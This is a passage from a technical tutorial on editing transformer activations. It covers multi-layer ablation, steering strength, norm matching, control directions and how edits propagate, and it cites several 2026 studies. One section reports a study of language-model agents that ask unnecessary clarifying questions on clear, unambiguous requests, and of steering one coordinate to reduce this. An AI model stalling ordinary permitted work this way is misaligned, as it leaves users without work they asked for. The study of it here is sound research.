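An edit at one token leaves the concept in place at the others. If a researcher edits only "that" in "The king from Paris said that", the original gender information is still at "king", and an attention head in a later layer may copy it from there.

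Models can also store a concept at tokens whose own meaning is unrelated to it. Tigges and colleagues ablated a sentiment direction in Pythia-2.8b, using reviews that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly. Ablating the direction at every token and layer cut accuracy from 100% to 62%. Ablating it only at the commas cut accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, and an experiment that edited only the adjectives would have missed this effect. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with the average comma activation cut accuracy by 19 points, so almost everything the commas contributed to this task seems to lie along that direction.

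When the model generates text, the researcher must also decide whether to edit once or at each new token. A single edit at the last token of the prompt directly changes the choice of the first new token. It can also affect later tokens, which attend to the edited position in the layers above the edit and may follow a different first token. Editing at every step has a stronger effect. Tigges and colleagues steered GPT-2 small this way by adding a multiple of the sentiment direction to the first layer's stream on each forward pass, and the continuations became steadily more negative as the multiple grew. Each new activation may already reflect earlier edits through attention, so repeated steering can move the coordinate by more than α. Setting the coordinate to a target value at every step avoids this overshoot at the edited layer.

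The same difference appears when the edit is applied at many layers. Steering by 0.5 at each of 80 layers adds a total of 40 along d if no layer removes any of it, whereas ablating at each layer resets the coordinate to the same value every time.

Researchers ablate at every layer because a single-layer ablation doesn't keep the concept out of the stream. Suppose that h′ is the edited activation, with a coordinate of zero, and that the next block adds F. The coordinate after that block is

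d·(h′ + F) = d·F

and nothing forces this to be zero. The block computes F from the rest of the activation and from other tokens, which may contain the same information in another form. If the model would normally write gender at that block, it can do so again.

Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, erased a galaxy's spatial extent from the output of the model's first block, but a linear probe could read it again one layer later. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, patched a direction in a 12-block image model by swapping the coordinate for depth (how far away a surface is). After a patch at layer 8, a probe at layer 9 registered 76% of the change, and a probe at layer 12 registered 18%. After a patch at layer 1, the next layer's probe registered only 12%. Sanghavi concludes that later blocks partly recompute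 depth. However, each layer's probe had its own direction, so some of the loss could come from the direction rotating between layers rather than from blocks overwriting the patch.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) takes a direction from layer 40 of a language model and removes it at all 80 layers, because later layers can rewrite the component. This reduced a behaviour the paper calls derailing from 21 of 50 completions to 9 in one half of the data, and from 23 of 50 to 5 in the other. The experiment tests whether the behaviour depends on anything any layer writes along d, which is a broader question than whether it depends on the coordinate at layer 40. It can also miss the concept at layers where the concept's direction has rotated away from d.

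*LEACE* deals with the rotation by fitting a separate edit for each layer. It fits the edits from the first layer to the last and applies each one before fitting the next. Fitting them all on the unedited model could fail, because an edit at one layer changes the activations at every later layer.

### Setting one coordinate in an agent

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, applied a single-coordinate edit to a language-model agent's decision. The agent saw a one-line task, such as "Ship the Sam draft now", and a workspace with three items. It had to reply with either an action on one item or a clarifying question. Many models asked a question even when only one item fitted the request. The study needed models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on such clear requests, and five of the thirteen candidates did.

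For each model they trained a logistic regression probe to predict from the last token of the prompt whether the model would ask or act, and used its normalised weights as d. They then took clear requests on which the model was about to ask and set the coordinate to a fixed target. This is the mean ablation formula with the average of one class in place of the overall average. They tried two targets:

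class mean: t = m_act

extrapolated: t = m_act + (m_act − m_ask)

where m_act and m_ask are the average coordinates in training episodes where the model acted and asked. The edit touched one layer and one token, once, and the model generated the rest of its reply unedited. An episode counted as flipped if the first token of an action now had a higher logit than the first token of a question.

| Model | Flipped at class mean | Flipped at extrapolated value | Test episodes |
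|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 20% | 97% | 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 12% | 83% | 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 20% | 72% | 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 16% | 95% | 81 |
| Phi-4 | 75% | 100% | 24 |

The class-mean column is more informative about how the models normally decide than the headline range of 72% to 100%. In four of the five models, setting the coordinate to a value typical of episodes where the model acts usually wasn't enough to make it act, so other parts of the activation must also have favoured asking. Using a probe direction may be part of the reason, because a patch along a probe can transfer much less than the full difference between two classes, as the gender and formality example showed.

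The extrapolated value is probably well outside the usual range. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.997 at some layer in every model. If the two classes had normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.997 would put their means about 3.9 standard deviations apart, and the extrapolated target would lie another 3.9 beyond the acting mean. Zavattari and colleagues ran their random-direction controls only at the class mean, so the high flip rates have no matching control.

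When Zavattari and colleagues let Qwen write full replies under the extrapolated edit, it produced well-formed actions in 99% of them and chose the right item in 95%. Gemma chose the right item in all 65 of its episodes that flipped in this test. An edit that merely damaged the models would probably have disrupted their choice of item too.

The edit's effect depended heavily on the layer. In Qwen, it flipped no episodes at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. The best layer was between 55% and 81% of the way through the network, depending on the model. The probes could predict the decision at earlier layers than those where the edit worked.

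A second probe measured whether the request was ambiguous. Setting its coordinate to "clearly unambiguous" removed at most one of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in gemma. Changing whether the models represented the request as clear therefore made almost no difference to whether they asked a question.

Zavattari and colleagues edited Qwen while it was running, but only when one of the two probes indicated a clear request and the other an upcoming question. In three runs of 200 new episodes, failures fell from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16, and the model asked only two to four fewer of its roughly 93 legitimate questions. Adding an instruction not to ask unnecessary questions made the simulated overseer intervene more often in every run.

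In gemma, the probe direction predicted the decision best, but editing a different direction flipped the decision more often. Zavattari and colleagues computed this instruction direction as the difference of means between prompts that told the model always to ask and prompts that told it never to ask. Setting the coordinate along the instruction direction to its class mean flipped the decision in all 76 episodes, while editing the probe direction flipped it in 9. In Qwen, the instruction direction flipped 5 of 74 decisions and the probe direction flipped 15. Zavattari and colleagues didn't record how far each edit moved the activation, so the instruction direction may have done better in gemma partly because its edit was larger.

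## How large should the edit be, and which controls isolate the direction?

One edit can outperform another only because it moves the activation further, as may have happened when Zavattari and colleagues compared their probe and instruction directions. Researchers often deal with this by "norm matching" (a vector's norm is its length), but they use the term for three different practices.

### Three practices with one name

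As before, δ is the difference of class means and d is the unit vector along it. The edit e is the vector that the researcher adds to h.

Scaling to the natural gap sets the edit's length from the data:

e = k‖δ‖d

With k = 1, the edit is as long as the average difference between real inputs with and without the concept.

Edit-size matching gives a control edit along some other direction r the same length as the edit under test:

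e_control = ‖e‖ r/‖r‖

Norm preservation keeps the length of the activation itself:

h′ = ‖h‖ (h + e)/‖h + e‖

An experiment can satisfy one of these without satisfying the others. In the running example, h = (2, 1, 2) has length 3, and the directional patch adds 0.5d = (0.3, 0.4, 0). If the class averages are 0.5 apart along d, the patch is as long as the natural gap between them. A control edit of length 0.5 along (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to d, produces (2.4, 0.7, 2). The two edits are the same size, but neither preserves the activation's norm, which rises to 3.35 with the patch and 3.20 with the control. Two edits of equal size could also both be ten times as long as the natural gap.

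### The natural gap as a yardstick

In a directional patch, the difference between two coordinates taken from actual activations sets the size of the edit. For steering, the researcher has to specify a unit of strength, and the choice of unit can change the size of the edit several-fold.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) examines whether adding a fear direction makes the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B more likely to declare earthquake-damaged buildings unsafe. The direction was the difference between the model's average activations for frightening and for emotionally neutral photographs. At layers 22 to 24, this difference had a length of 33 to 59, while the activations themselves had average lengths of about 244 to 391. Steering "at strength 1" could mean adding a vector of either length, and the second is roughly seven times the first. Zhou used the length of the difference as the unit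 and expected the larger edit to produce degenerate text.

Even an edit the size of the natural gap can be too large. On the photographs that Zhou used to choose the strength, the share of "fear" answers rose from 5.4% without steering to 12.9% at half a gap, 17.9% at one gap and 60.4% at two. But balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the four emotion classes, fell from 61% to 34% at one gap and 37% at two (guessing would give 25%). For sadness, even half a gap was too much, and the model answered "sadness" for at least 98.6% of the photographs at every positive strength Zhou tried. One possible reason is that Zhou measured the gap at the last token of the prompt but steered throughout the prompt and the reply, so the total edit may have been much larger than the gap measured at one token.

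Zhou therefore steered the building task at half a gap. The model flagged 76% of the unsafe buildings, up from 27%. Steering by the same distance in a random direction had no significant effect, and neither did steering by half a gap along the happiness direction. The fear direction made the model more likely to say "unsafe" without making it better at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones. Its d′, the usual measure of discrimination, fell from 1.52 to 1.03.

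The gap between the class averages also depends on the direction along which it is measured. Along the difference of means, it is the full distance between the averages, and along any other direction it is smaller. In the gender and formality example, the averages were 1 apart, but only 0.78 apart along the probe. Steering along the probe by the full distance would therefore overshoot the gap by about 28%.

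### What it costs to keep the length fixed

Rescaling the patched activation from length 3.35 back to 3 multiplies every coordinate by 0.894. The coordinate that the patch set therefore drops from 2.5 to about 2.24, which leaves less than half of the intended increase.

To have both length 3 and coordinate 2.5, the researcher must shrink the rest of the activation. The part of h perpendicular to d is (0.8, −0.6, 2), with length √5 ≈ 2.24. By Pythagoras, the new perpendicular part can only have length √(9 − 6.25) ≈ 1.66, which is 26% less. Rotation does this in one step:

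h′ = cos(θ) h + sin(θ) ‖h‖ u

Here u is a unit vector orthogonal to h. To turn h towards d, u must be the part of d perpendicular to h, rescaled to length 1. In the example, u ≈ (0.21, 0.78, −0.60). The angle between h and d is 48.2°, and a vector of length 3 with coordinate 2.5 along d makes an angle of 33.6° with d, so θ is 48.2° − 33.6° = 14.6°.

| Edit | Result | Coordinate along d | Length of the rest | Total length | Distance moved |
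|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 2) | 2.00 | 2.24 | 3.00 | 0 |
| Directional patch | (2.30, 1.40, 2.00) | 2.50 | 2.24 | 3.35 | 0.50 |
| Patch, then rescale | (2.06, 1.25, 1.79) | 2.24 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.33 |
| Rotation by 14.6° | (2.09, 1.56, 1.48) | 2.50 | 1.66 | 3.00 | 0.76 |

The rotation moves the activation about 50% further than the patch, and most of the extra movement is unrelated to the concept. If another concept's direction is perpendicular to d, the rotation shrinks the activation's coordinate along it by 26%.

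Skipping the rescaling doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because after normalisation the next layer receives the same input from the directional patch as from its rescaled version. In both, the concept has increased less than the researcher intended and everything else has shrunk by 11%. The two versions then start to differ in direction, because later layers add their outputs to the stream, and a given output changes the direction of a short vector more than that of a long one.

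The rest of the activation shrinks unusually sharply in this example because d accounts for so much of h. With the proportions Zhou measured, the natural gap is about a seventh of the activation's length. For an activation of length 7 with a coordinate of zero and a natural gap of 1, rotating until the coordinate is 1 shrinks the rest by only 1%. Rotating until it is 5 shrinks the rest by 30%, and rotating until it is 7 removes the rest entirely.

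### Does length matter?

The case for rotation is that an activation's direction carries the concept and its length doesn't. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) tested this in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, using seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets on truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment. They trained one set of probes on the raw activations, another on activations divided by their length, and a third on the length alone. The first two performed almost equally well and the third stayed close to chance, which suggests that, for these concepts at least, nearly all the information is in the direction.

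However, activations lie only roughly on a sphere. At the intermediate layers of the Llama and Qwen models, the standard deviation of activation length is typically 10 to 15% of the mean, and in Gemma it is much larger. A patch that lengthens an activation by 12%, as in the example, would therefore stay within the ordinary range of lengths.

The activation's length also affected how much strong steering harmed the models' performance. Aparin and Gaintseva edited every token at one layer, three quarters of the way through each network, and set the cosine between the activation and d to a target γ. They did this either by rotating the activation, which keeps its length, or by adding enough of d to reach the target, which lets the length grow. In the running example, the rotation gives a cosine of 0.83. Adding 1.37d gives the same cosine and produces (2.82, 2.10, 2), which points in the same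 direction as the rotated activation but has length 4.05. At high γ, rotation raised the models' perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text) and lowered their scores on general-knowledge questions much more than addition did.

They then varied the length directly. At γ = 0.7, making the rotated activation 20% longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while scores on the steered task stayed within about 2.5 percentage points across all the lengths they tried. They hypothesize that length sets how much information a token can hold, so forcing a strong concept into a fixed length displaces other information.

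This explanation is doubtful because normalisation removes the extra length before the next layer uses the activation. A longer vector does dilute what later layers add, so perhaps those layers respond badly to a strongly steered activation and the dilution limits the harm. Either way, length doesn't fully explain the difference, because rescaling the result of ordinary steering also changes only the length, and this had little effect on the models' performance. Ordinary steering turns long activations less than short ones, whereas the other two methods force every token to the same angle. The difference may therefore come from the tokens that ordinary steering would hardly have turned.

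These results matter less for directional patching than for strong steering. Raising an activation's cosine with the direction from zero to 0.7 by addition requires a vector almost as long as the activation itself. If Zhou's ratio is typical, that length is about seven natural gaps. For a patch of one natural gap, rotation and addition should give similar results, and addition has the advantage of leaving the other coordinates unchanged.

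### What happens as the dose grows

Researchers usually choose a steering strength by trying several. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) works out what should happen as the strength increases. The paper proves most of its results for a simplified model with no layers, in which every context has its own freely trained vector and a matrix turns that vector into logits. In this model, each concept is a set of words, each context belongs to one concept, and the training probabilities have been learned perfectly.

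In that setting, steering by α times the difference of class means multiplies the probability of each word z by exp(αM(z)), and the model then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1:

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) exp(αM(z))

For a word z, M(z) is its average log-probability in contexts that express the concept, minus its average in contexts that don't. As steering gets stronger, a word gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of all words, weighted by their current probabilities. That average keeps rising, so it eventually exceeds the M of almost every word. The probability of a typical word therefore rises to a single peak and then falls, and only the words with the highest M keep gaining probability.

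Suppose that M is 2 for "queen", 1 for "she" and 0 for "the", and that these are the only words.

| Strength α | "queen" | "she" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% | 79% |
| 1 | 5% | 39% | 56% |
| 2 | 19% | 53% | 28% |
| 4 | 72% | 26% | 2% |

The probability of "she" peaks at 53% when α is about 2.2. Beyond that, the edit is too large, and the model outputs "queen" where the sentence needs a pronoun. This failure doesn't show up in the logit difference between "she" and "the", which keeps rising by 1 per unit of α.

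Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the total probability of the target concept's words always increases with α, along an S-shaped curve. The loss on ordinary text grows with the square of a small α:

ΔCE ≈ ½ α² · Var(M)

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the model's predictions, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small dose thus quadruples the damage. The formula has no term in α itself because a perfectly trained model is already at its minimum loss. Real models are not perfectly trained, so for them this can only be approximate.

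They also show that in actual transformers, if a researcher steers every token and keeps increasing α, the steering vector dominates everything else in the stream. After the final normalisation only its direction is left, so the logits approach the same values for every prompt. An experiment with such a large α shows which words the model's output matrix associates with the direction, but not how the model combines the concept with a sentence.

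Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and found the single peaks, the curved loss near zero and the plateau at high doses. They multiply the raw difference of means by α, so an edit at α = 200 is 200 times the natural gap between the means. At that size, the most likely next words for "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". The concept's frequency in generated text mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens.

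Reporting several edit strengths is useful because a single strength can't show where an experiment sits on these curves. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* for multiple-choice questions that Qwen3-32B answered correctly in their original wording but incorrectly after a rewrite. At layer 54 of 64, they moved the final token's activation part or all of the way back to its value under the original wording. For 187 failures, they measured the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong answer's logit.

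| Share of the distance | Average gain in margin | Failures rescued |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.11 | 17.6% |
| 50% | 2.27 | 51.3% |
| 75% | 3.48 | 69.0% |
| 100% (full patch) | 4.79 | 80.7% |

The margin grows almost in proportion to the dose, while the share of rescued failures levels off. A failure is rescued when the gain in margin exceeds the amount by which the model was wrong, so smaller doses rescue the cases where the model was only slightly wrong. The margins show no sign that later layers counteract larger edits, though the share of rescued failures alone might suggest it.

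### What each control rules out

When a patch of a sensible size changes the model's answer, the researcher has to rule out other explanations before attributing the change to the direction. Each control tests a different one.

| Control | How to make it | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replacement | Overwrite the activation with its own saved value | The editing code itself changes the output |
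| Equal-length random direction | Draw a direction uniformly and give it the edit's length | Any push of this length would do |
| Orthogonal direction | Remove the component along d from a random direction and rescale | The output would change even if the coordinate stayed fixed |
| Shuffled-label direction | Permute the labels, find the direction again and rescale | The method finds an effective direction for any grouping of these inputs |
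| Random direction with the data's covariance | Multiply a vector of independent normal numbers by Σ^(1/2) and rescale | Any direction along which activations normally vary would do |

Self-replacement should change nothing at all, so even a tiny effect points to a bug or a rounding problem. With the random controls, the number of draws matters. Zhou calculates

p = (1 + number of controls that do at least as well) / (1 + number of controls)

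so 20 random directions can't give a p-value below 0.048, and a single one can't go below 0.5.

Hu and colleagues compared their edit with random and orthogonal ones in 72 of the failures, with eight draws of each control per case. Moving halfway back to the original activation rescued 51.4% of the failures and raised the margin by 2.153 on average. Random edits of the same length rescued 2.78% and raised it by 0.013, while orthogonal ones rescued 1.56% and lowered it by 0.005. The orthogonal control added little to the random one, as one would expect, because random directions are already almost perpendicular to the edit.

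Such a wide gap rules out the possibility that any push would work, but it is weaker evidence about what the direction contains. For a given length, a step directly towards the original activation reduces the distance to it more than any other step, while a random step usually increases that distance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the edit might have worked only because it brought the activation closer to a state from which the model answers correctly.

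Hu and colleagues used a stronger control in a later experiment on new questions. They edited the output of the attention layer and took some of the control directions from other questions with the same correct answer letter, so these directions carried real information, including information about the letter. Each question's own direction repaired 16 of 37 failures (43%), compared with 10 of 148 (7%) for directions from other questions and none of 148 for random directions. Information about the answer letter therefore explains at most a little of the effect. Because Hu and colleagues compute a new direction for every question, this isn't evidence for a single concept direction that works across inputs.

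### When random directions are too easy to beat

Random directions have two weaknesses as controls. They barely overlap with the concept direction, as in Henry's ablations. Activations also vary a great deal along some directions but very little along most others, and training puts little pressure on later layers to use the low-variance directions.

Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions, with variance 100 along ten of them and variance 1 along the rest. A uniformly random direction has on average 1% of its squared length in the ten high-variance dimensions. A random direction drawn with the data's covariance has about half its squared length there, since those dimensions account for 1,000 of the total variance of 1,990. A concept direction computed from a difference of means probably resembles the second kind more than the first. Zhou and Hu and colleagues both drew their random directions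 uniformly, so their comparisons don't rule out that other high-variance directions would have worked too.

For a difference of means, shuffling the labels produces nearly the same control without a separate calculation. Splitting the inputs at random into two groups of n and subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's gives a random direction with covariance of about (2/n)Σ, where Σ is the covariance of all the activations. Its length shrinks as n grows, so it needs rescaling to the length of the real edit. This control is slightly conservative because Σ includes variation due to the concept itself, and some shuffled directions will overlap with d by chance.

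Shuffling is more informative when the method fits or selects something. For example, if distributed alignment search can also learn a direction that produces scrambled answers, its success with the real answers means little. Zhou calls shuffled labels the strongest control in that study because they test the whole selection procedure, but applied them only to the selection of individual neurons, not to the fear direction.

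Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, shows how much the choice of control can matter. Shan tested whether a change of operation in one domain carries over to another in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shan recorded the model's activations when it had to give the number before 3 and the number after 3, and took the difference. If the change carries over, adding this difference while the model works out the letter after "i" should move its answer from "j" towards "h". Copying the numerical answer, 2, wouldn't produce this shift, because "h" is the eighth letter.

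Shan recorded 38 edits at each of two layers, for each starting number and each direction of transfer between the two domains. One was the real difference, one was the difference for a wrong pair of operations, and 32 were random directions. The other four, which should do nothing, were adding zero, an identity edit, and two forms of self-replacement. Shan discarded the whole set of 38 if a length-matched control's length, stored as a 16-bit number, differed from the real edit's in even one bit.

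The edits that should have done nothing had exactly zero effect in all 1,344 cases. On the normalised scale, the real difference moved the model 0.554 of the way from its original answer to the target answer. Random directions moved it about 0.034, so with this control alone, 94% of the effect would appear specific to the operation. The wrong pair of operations moved it about 0.287, which leaves only 0.267, or 48%, that appears specific. Some of the wrong pair's effect may have been generic. If the pair was "after" to "mirror image", for example, it would still have pushed the model away from its "after" answer.

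Shan fixed the candidates, controls and pass criteria before looking at the confirmation data, but in a private record rather than a public registry. Of 36 combinations of wording, domains and operations, this was the only one to pass in both halves of the study, with a p-value of 0.007 after correction for all 36. A rerun with different software gave identical effects, which is good evidence that the code was right but adds no new data. The advantage over the wrong operations was 0.375 in one direction of transfer and 0.159 in the other. The result therefore supports one narrow case of transfer.

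### Matching edits that cover several tokens

When a patch covers several tokens, "the same length" can mean the same total length or the same length at each token. Suppose the edit under test has length 3 at one token and 4 at the next, while the control has lengths 4 and 3. Both have a total length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so matching the total would leave the control unchanged. Matching at each token would multiply the control by 3/4 at the first token and 4/3 at the second.

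Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, measured how much this choice matters. The unit activations that a sparse autoencoder's encoder assigns are not the only ones that can reconstruct a given vector, and other sets can do it at least as well. Patching the same units with a different set gives a somewhat different edit. Zhang and colleagues compared such edits with the one from the autoencoder's own encoder, after equalising their strength in one of three ways:

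total: multiply the whole edit by ‖v_ref‖/‖v_alt‖

per position: multiply the edit at token t by ‖v_ref,t‖/‖v_alt,t‖

output: choose one multiplier for which both edits shift the next-word probabilities equally far

In the first formula, v_ref and v_alt are the reference and alternative edits, each joined across all its tokens into one long vector. The output method measures the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ.

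On 304 new inputs that tested whether Llama-3.1-8B would choose "is" or "are", the reference edit switched the model to the donor's verb 175 times. With total matching, the alternative edit missed 11 of these switches and produced one that the reference edit had not. With output matching, both edits led to the same verb on every input. The average difference between their effects was 0.181 logits under total matching and 0.021 under output matching. On 24 inputs that tested "himself" against "herself" in Gemma-2-2B, per-position matching brought the edits closest, with an average difference of 0.012, compared with 0.047 for output matching and 0.085 for total matching. The two edits were nearly parallel on these inputs but spread their length differently over the tokens, a difference that per-position matching corrects. This sample is too small to rank the matching methods in general.

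Per-position matching doesn't guarantee equal effects. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues constructed edits that had the same length as the reference edit at every token but were less aligned with its direction. On the 478 inputs where output matching was possible, the edits' effects differed from the reference by 0.752 logits on average, and output matching reduced this difference to 0.028. Output matching uses the model's response to the input being evaluated, so it builds part of the result into the comparison. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat it as a diagnostic.

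For a directional patch at several tokens, per-position matching is the better default for random controls, because a concept may matter at one token and not at the next. Output matching could supplement it by testing whether a random edit that disturbs the model's predictions as much as the patch does also moves the answer in the same direction. Matching lengths can't test this, because two edits of equal length at one layer may grow to very different sizes in later layers.

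## How does an edit at one layer reach the output?

An edit reaches the output by two routes. The residual stream carries the added vector forward unchanged, and later layers that read the altered stream write different values to it.

### The carried edit and the responses to it

Let h(k) be the stream just before block k, and let F_k(h(k)) be everything that the block's attention and MLP layers add to it:

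h(k+1) = h(k) + F_k(h(k))

Now add an edit e just before block ℓ, so that h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ) + e. Applying the recursion to both runs and subtracting one from the other gives the difference after the last block, N:

h′(N+1) − h(N+1) = e + Σₖ [F_k(h′(k)) − F_k(h(k))], for k from ℓ to N

The direct effect of an edit on the final vector is the edit itself, which travels along the skip connections (the paths by which the stream bypasses each layer). The indirect effect is the sum of the changes the edit causes in every later block's output. These two effects add up exactly to the change in the final vector for an edit of any size.

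In the running example, the directional patch adds (0.3, 0.4, 0) to h = (2, 1, 2) and raises the coordinate along d from 2.0 to 2.5. Suppose two blocks follow and, for simplicity, neither normalises its input. Block A adds half the coordinate along d to the third entry. Block B adds twice the third entry to the first.

| Point in the network | Unedited | Edited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the edit | (2, 1, 2) | (2.3, 1.4, 2) | (0.3, 0.4, 0) |
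| After block A | (2, 1, 3) | (2.3, 1.4, 3.25) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.25) |
| After block B | (8, 1, 3) | (8.8, 1.4, 3.25) | (0.8, 0.4, 0.25) |

If the first entry is the logit difference between "she" and "he", the patch raises it by 0.8, of which 0.3 is direct and 0.5 indirect. Block B doesn't read the coordinate along d, so its output changes only because block A has turned the change in that coordinate into a change in the third entry.

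Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines a direct effect as the one that remains when all intermediate variables stay constant. To measure it for an edit, a researcher replaces every later layer's output with the one saved from the unedited run. Pearl points out that holding variables constant can't isolate an indirect effect in a nonlinear system. In a transformer, the researcher can instead subtract the direct effect from the total, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. The logits are slightly harder to split this way, because the final normalisation rescales both the direct and indirect parts by the length of the whole vector.

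What Vig and colleagues call the "indirect effect" is the whole effect of a patch, including both of the parts described here.

### How the edit gets to other tokens

The residual stream carries the edit forward only at its own token. The model predicts the next word from the final token's vector alone, so an edit at an earlier token such as "king" can affect the choice between "she" and "he" only through attention.

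At the token "that", an attention head adds

Σⱼ Aⱼ W xⱼ

where xⱼ is the normalised activation at token j, W is the matrix that determines what the head copies, and the weights Aⱼ sum to 1. Editing "king" changes what the head copies from there. If the weight on "king" is 0.5 and stays at 0.5, half of that change arrives at "that".

The edit can also change the attention weights, because they depend on a score that compares the activations at the two tokens. If the edit raises the score for "king" by 1, the weight goes from 0.50 to 0.73. The head then copies 46% more of everything it takes from "king", including information that the edit didn't change, and less from the other tokens. An edit along a direction that encodes only gender can therefore change how much information about royalty or Paris the final token receives.

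Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, estimated how much of a perturbation's effect on prediction loss passes through attention patterns. They perturbed activations in Pythia-410M and then restored the original attention patterns. This removed 28.4% of the increase in loss when the perturbations had rotated the activations, and 15.2% when the perturbations had changed only the activations' length. The rotations were in random directions, so the share could be quite different for a concept direction.

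### A growing stream dilutes the edit

Each layer normalises the stream before reading it, so an edit's effect on the layer depends on its size relative to the stream. A carried edit of length 5 is 10% of a stream of length 50 but only 1% of a stream of length 500.

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the residual stream gets longer with depth across a range of language models and prompts. In GPT-2 XL, its length grew by about 4.5% per layer on average, or roughly eightfold over the model's 48 blocks. At that rate, an edit carried forward unchanged loses half its size relative to the stream about every 16 blocks. They favour the explanation that normalisation makes it hard for a layer to cancel what is already in the stream but easy to overshadow it by writing something slightly larger. Later evidence for this growth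 is weaker. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) reports that activations in the stream "accelerate and grow denser over layers", which is consistent with growing length but doesn't measure it.

For a small edit, normalisation has a simple effect. Leaving aside constant factors and the subtraction of the mean that some versions include, it divides h by its length, and an edit e changes the result by about

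[e − (n·e) n] / ‖h‖, with n = h/‖h‖

Normalisation removes the part of the edit that lies along h, and the perpendicular part changes the normalised vector less when h is longer. In the running example, ‖h‖ = 3 and the perpendicular part of the 0.5 edit has length 0.37, so the normalised vector moves by about 0.37/3, or 0.12.

Dilution applies to the carried edit but not necessarily to the indirect effect, because later layers produce outputs comparable in size to the stream at those layers. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that MLP outputs in a Llama model were 40% to 70% as long as the stream leaving the same block. If the stream has length 100 and an MLP's output has length 50, a 10% change in that output is as long as a carried edit of length 5.

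### Predicting the effect from a gradient

Running the edited model gives the exact effect of an edit, but a researcher with thousands of candidate edits may want an estimate first. The usual estimate is linear. Near the unedited activation, a small change at block k's input becomes the same change multiplied by the Jacobian

J_k = I + F_k′

where I is the identity matrix, for the skip connection, and F_k′ is the matrix of derivatives of the block's output. Chaining the blocks gives the first-order prediction:

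final change ≈ J_N … J_(ℓ+1) J_ℓ e

For edits that spread to other tokens, h and e stand for the vectors at all tokens stacked together.

Multiplying out the product gives one term for each path through the network. In the two-block example, with A and B now standing for the blocks' derivative matrices, it is

(I + B)(I + A)e = e + Ae + Be + BAe

The edit reaches the output along four paths, which contribute the carried edit, (0.3, 0.4, 0); block A's response to the edit, (0, 0, 0.25); block B's response to the carried edit, which is zero; and block B's response to block A's change, (0.5, 0, 0). Because both blocks are linear, these terms sum to the exact change in the output. With ten later blocks there would be 1,024 paths.

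Nobody needs to compute the paths separately. One backward pass gives the gradient ∇Y of the logit difference Y at every layer and token, and the prediction for a directional patch is

ΔY ≈ (d·g − d·h)(∇Y·d)

This is the difference in coordinate times the slope along d. The method is known as attribution patching.

If the later layers are smooth, the error is at most

½ K ‖e‖²

where K is the largest curvature of Y anywhere on the straight line between the unedited and edited activations. Doubling the edit doubles the prediction but can quadruple the error.

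The gated MLPs in most current models show where this error comes from. Each unit multiplies two numbers it computes from the activation, one of which first passes through a nonlinear gate. Adila and colleagues derive the first-order change, which adds the effects of changing each factor while the other stays fixed. This leaves an error of order ‖e‖². Suppose the factors are 1 and 2, and an edit raises both by 0.1. The product rises by 0.31, from 2 to 2.31, while the first-order prediction is a rise of 0.30, so the error is 0.01. An edit ten times as large raises both factors by 1, and the product rises by 4, from 2 to 6. The prediction is a rise of 3, so the error is 1, which is one hundred times as large.

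Thresholds cause worse failures. Suppose a block adds u·ReLU(w·h − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the block writes along u only when w·h exceeds 1. If w·d = 1, adding c·d to h changes w·h by c.

| Starting w·h | Edit along d | Actual change | Gradient prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.3 | none | none |
| 0.5 | +1.0 | +0.5u | none |
| 1.2 | −1.0 | −0.2u | −1.0u |

An edit of 0.3 leaves the unit below its threshold. An edit of 1.0 takes the unit to 1.5, and the block adds 0.5u, but the gradient at the starting point is zero, so the predicted effect is also zero. In the last row, the unit starts slightly above its threshold and soon switches off during the ablation, so the gradient overstates the ablation's effect fivefold.

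The error bound above doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a smooth function and a ReLU has a corner. Smooth alternatives to ReLU have high curvature near the threshold, so K has to be the maximum curvature along the whole edit, not just the curvature at the start. A near-zero gradient may mean that the output doesn't depend on the direction, or only that the activation is on a plateau, where small edits hardly change later layers.

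Averaging the gradient along the edit gives the correct prediction in the toy case. From 0.5 to 1.5, the slope is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the predicted change is exactly 0.5u. But each extra point on the line requires another forward and backward pass, while a single forward pass with the edit would give the actual change.

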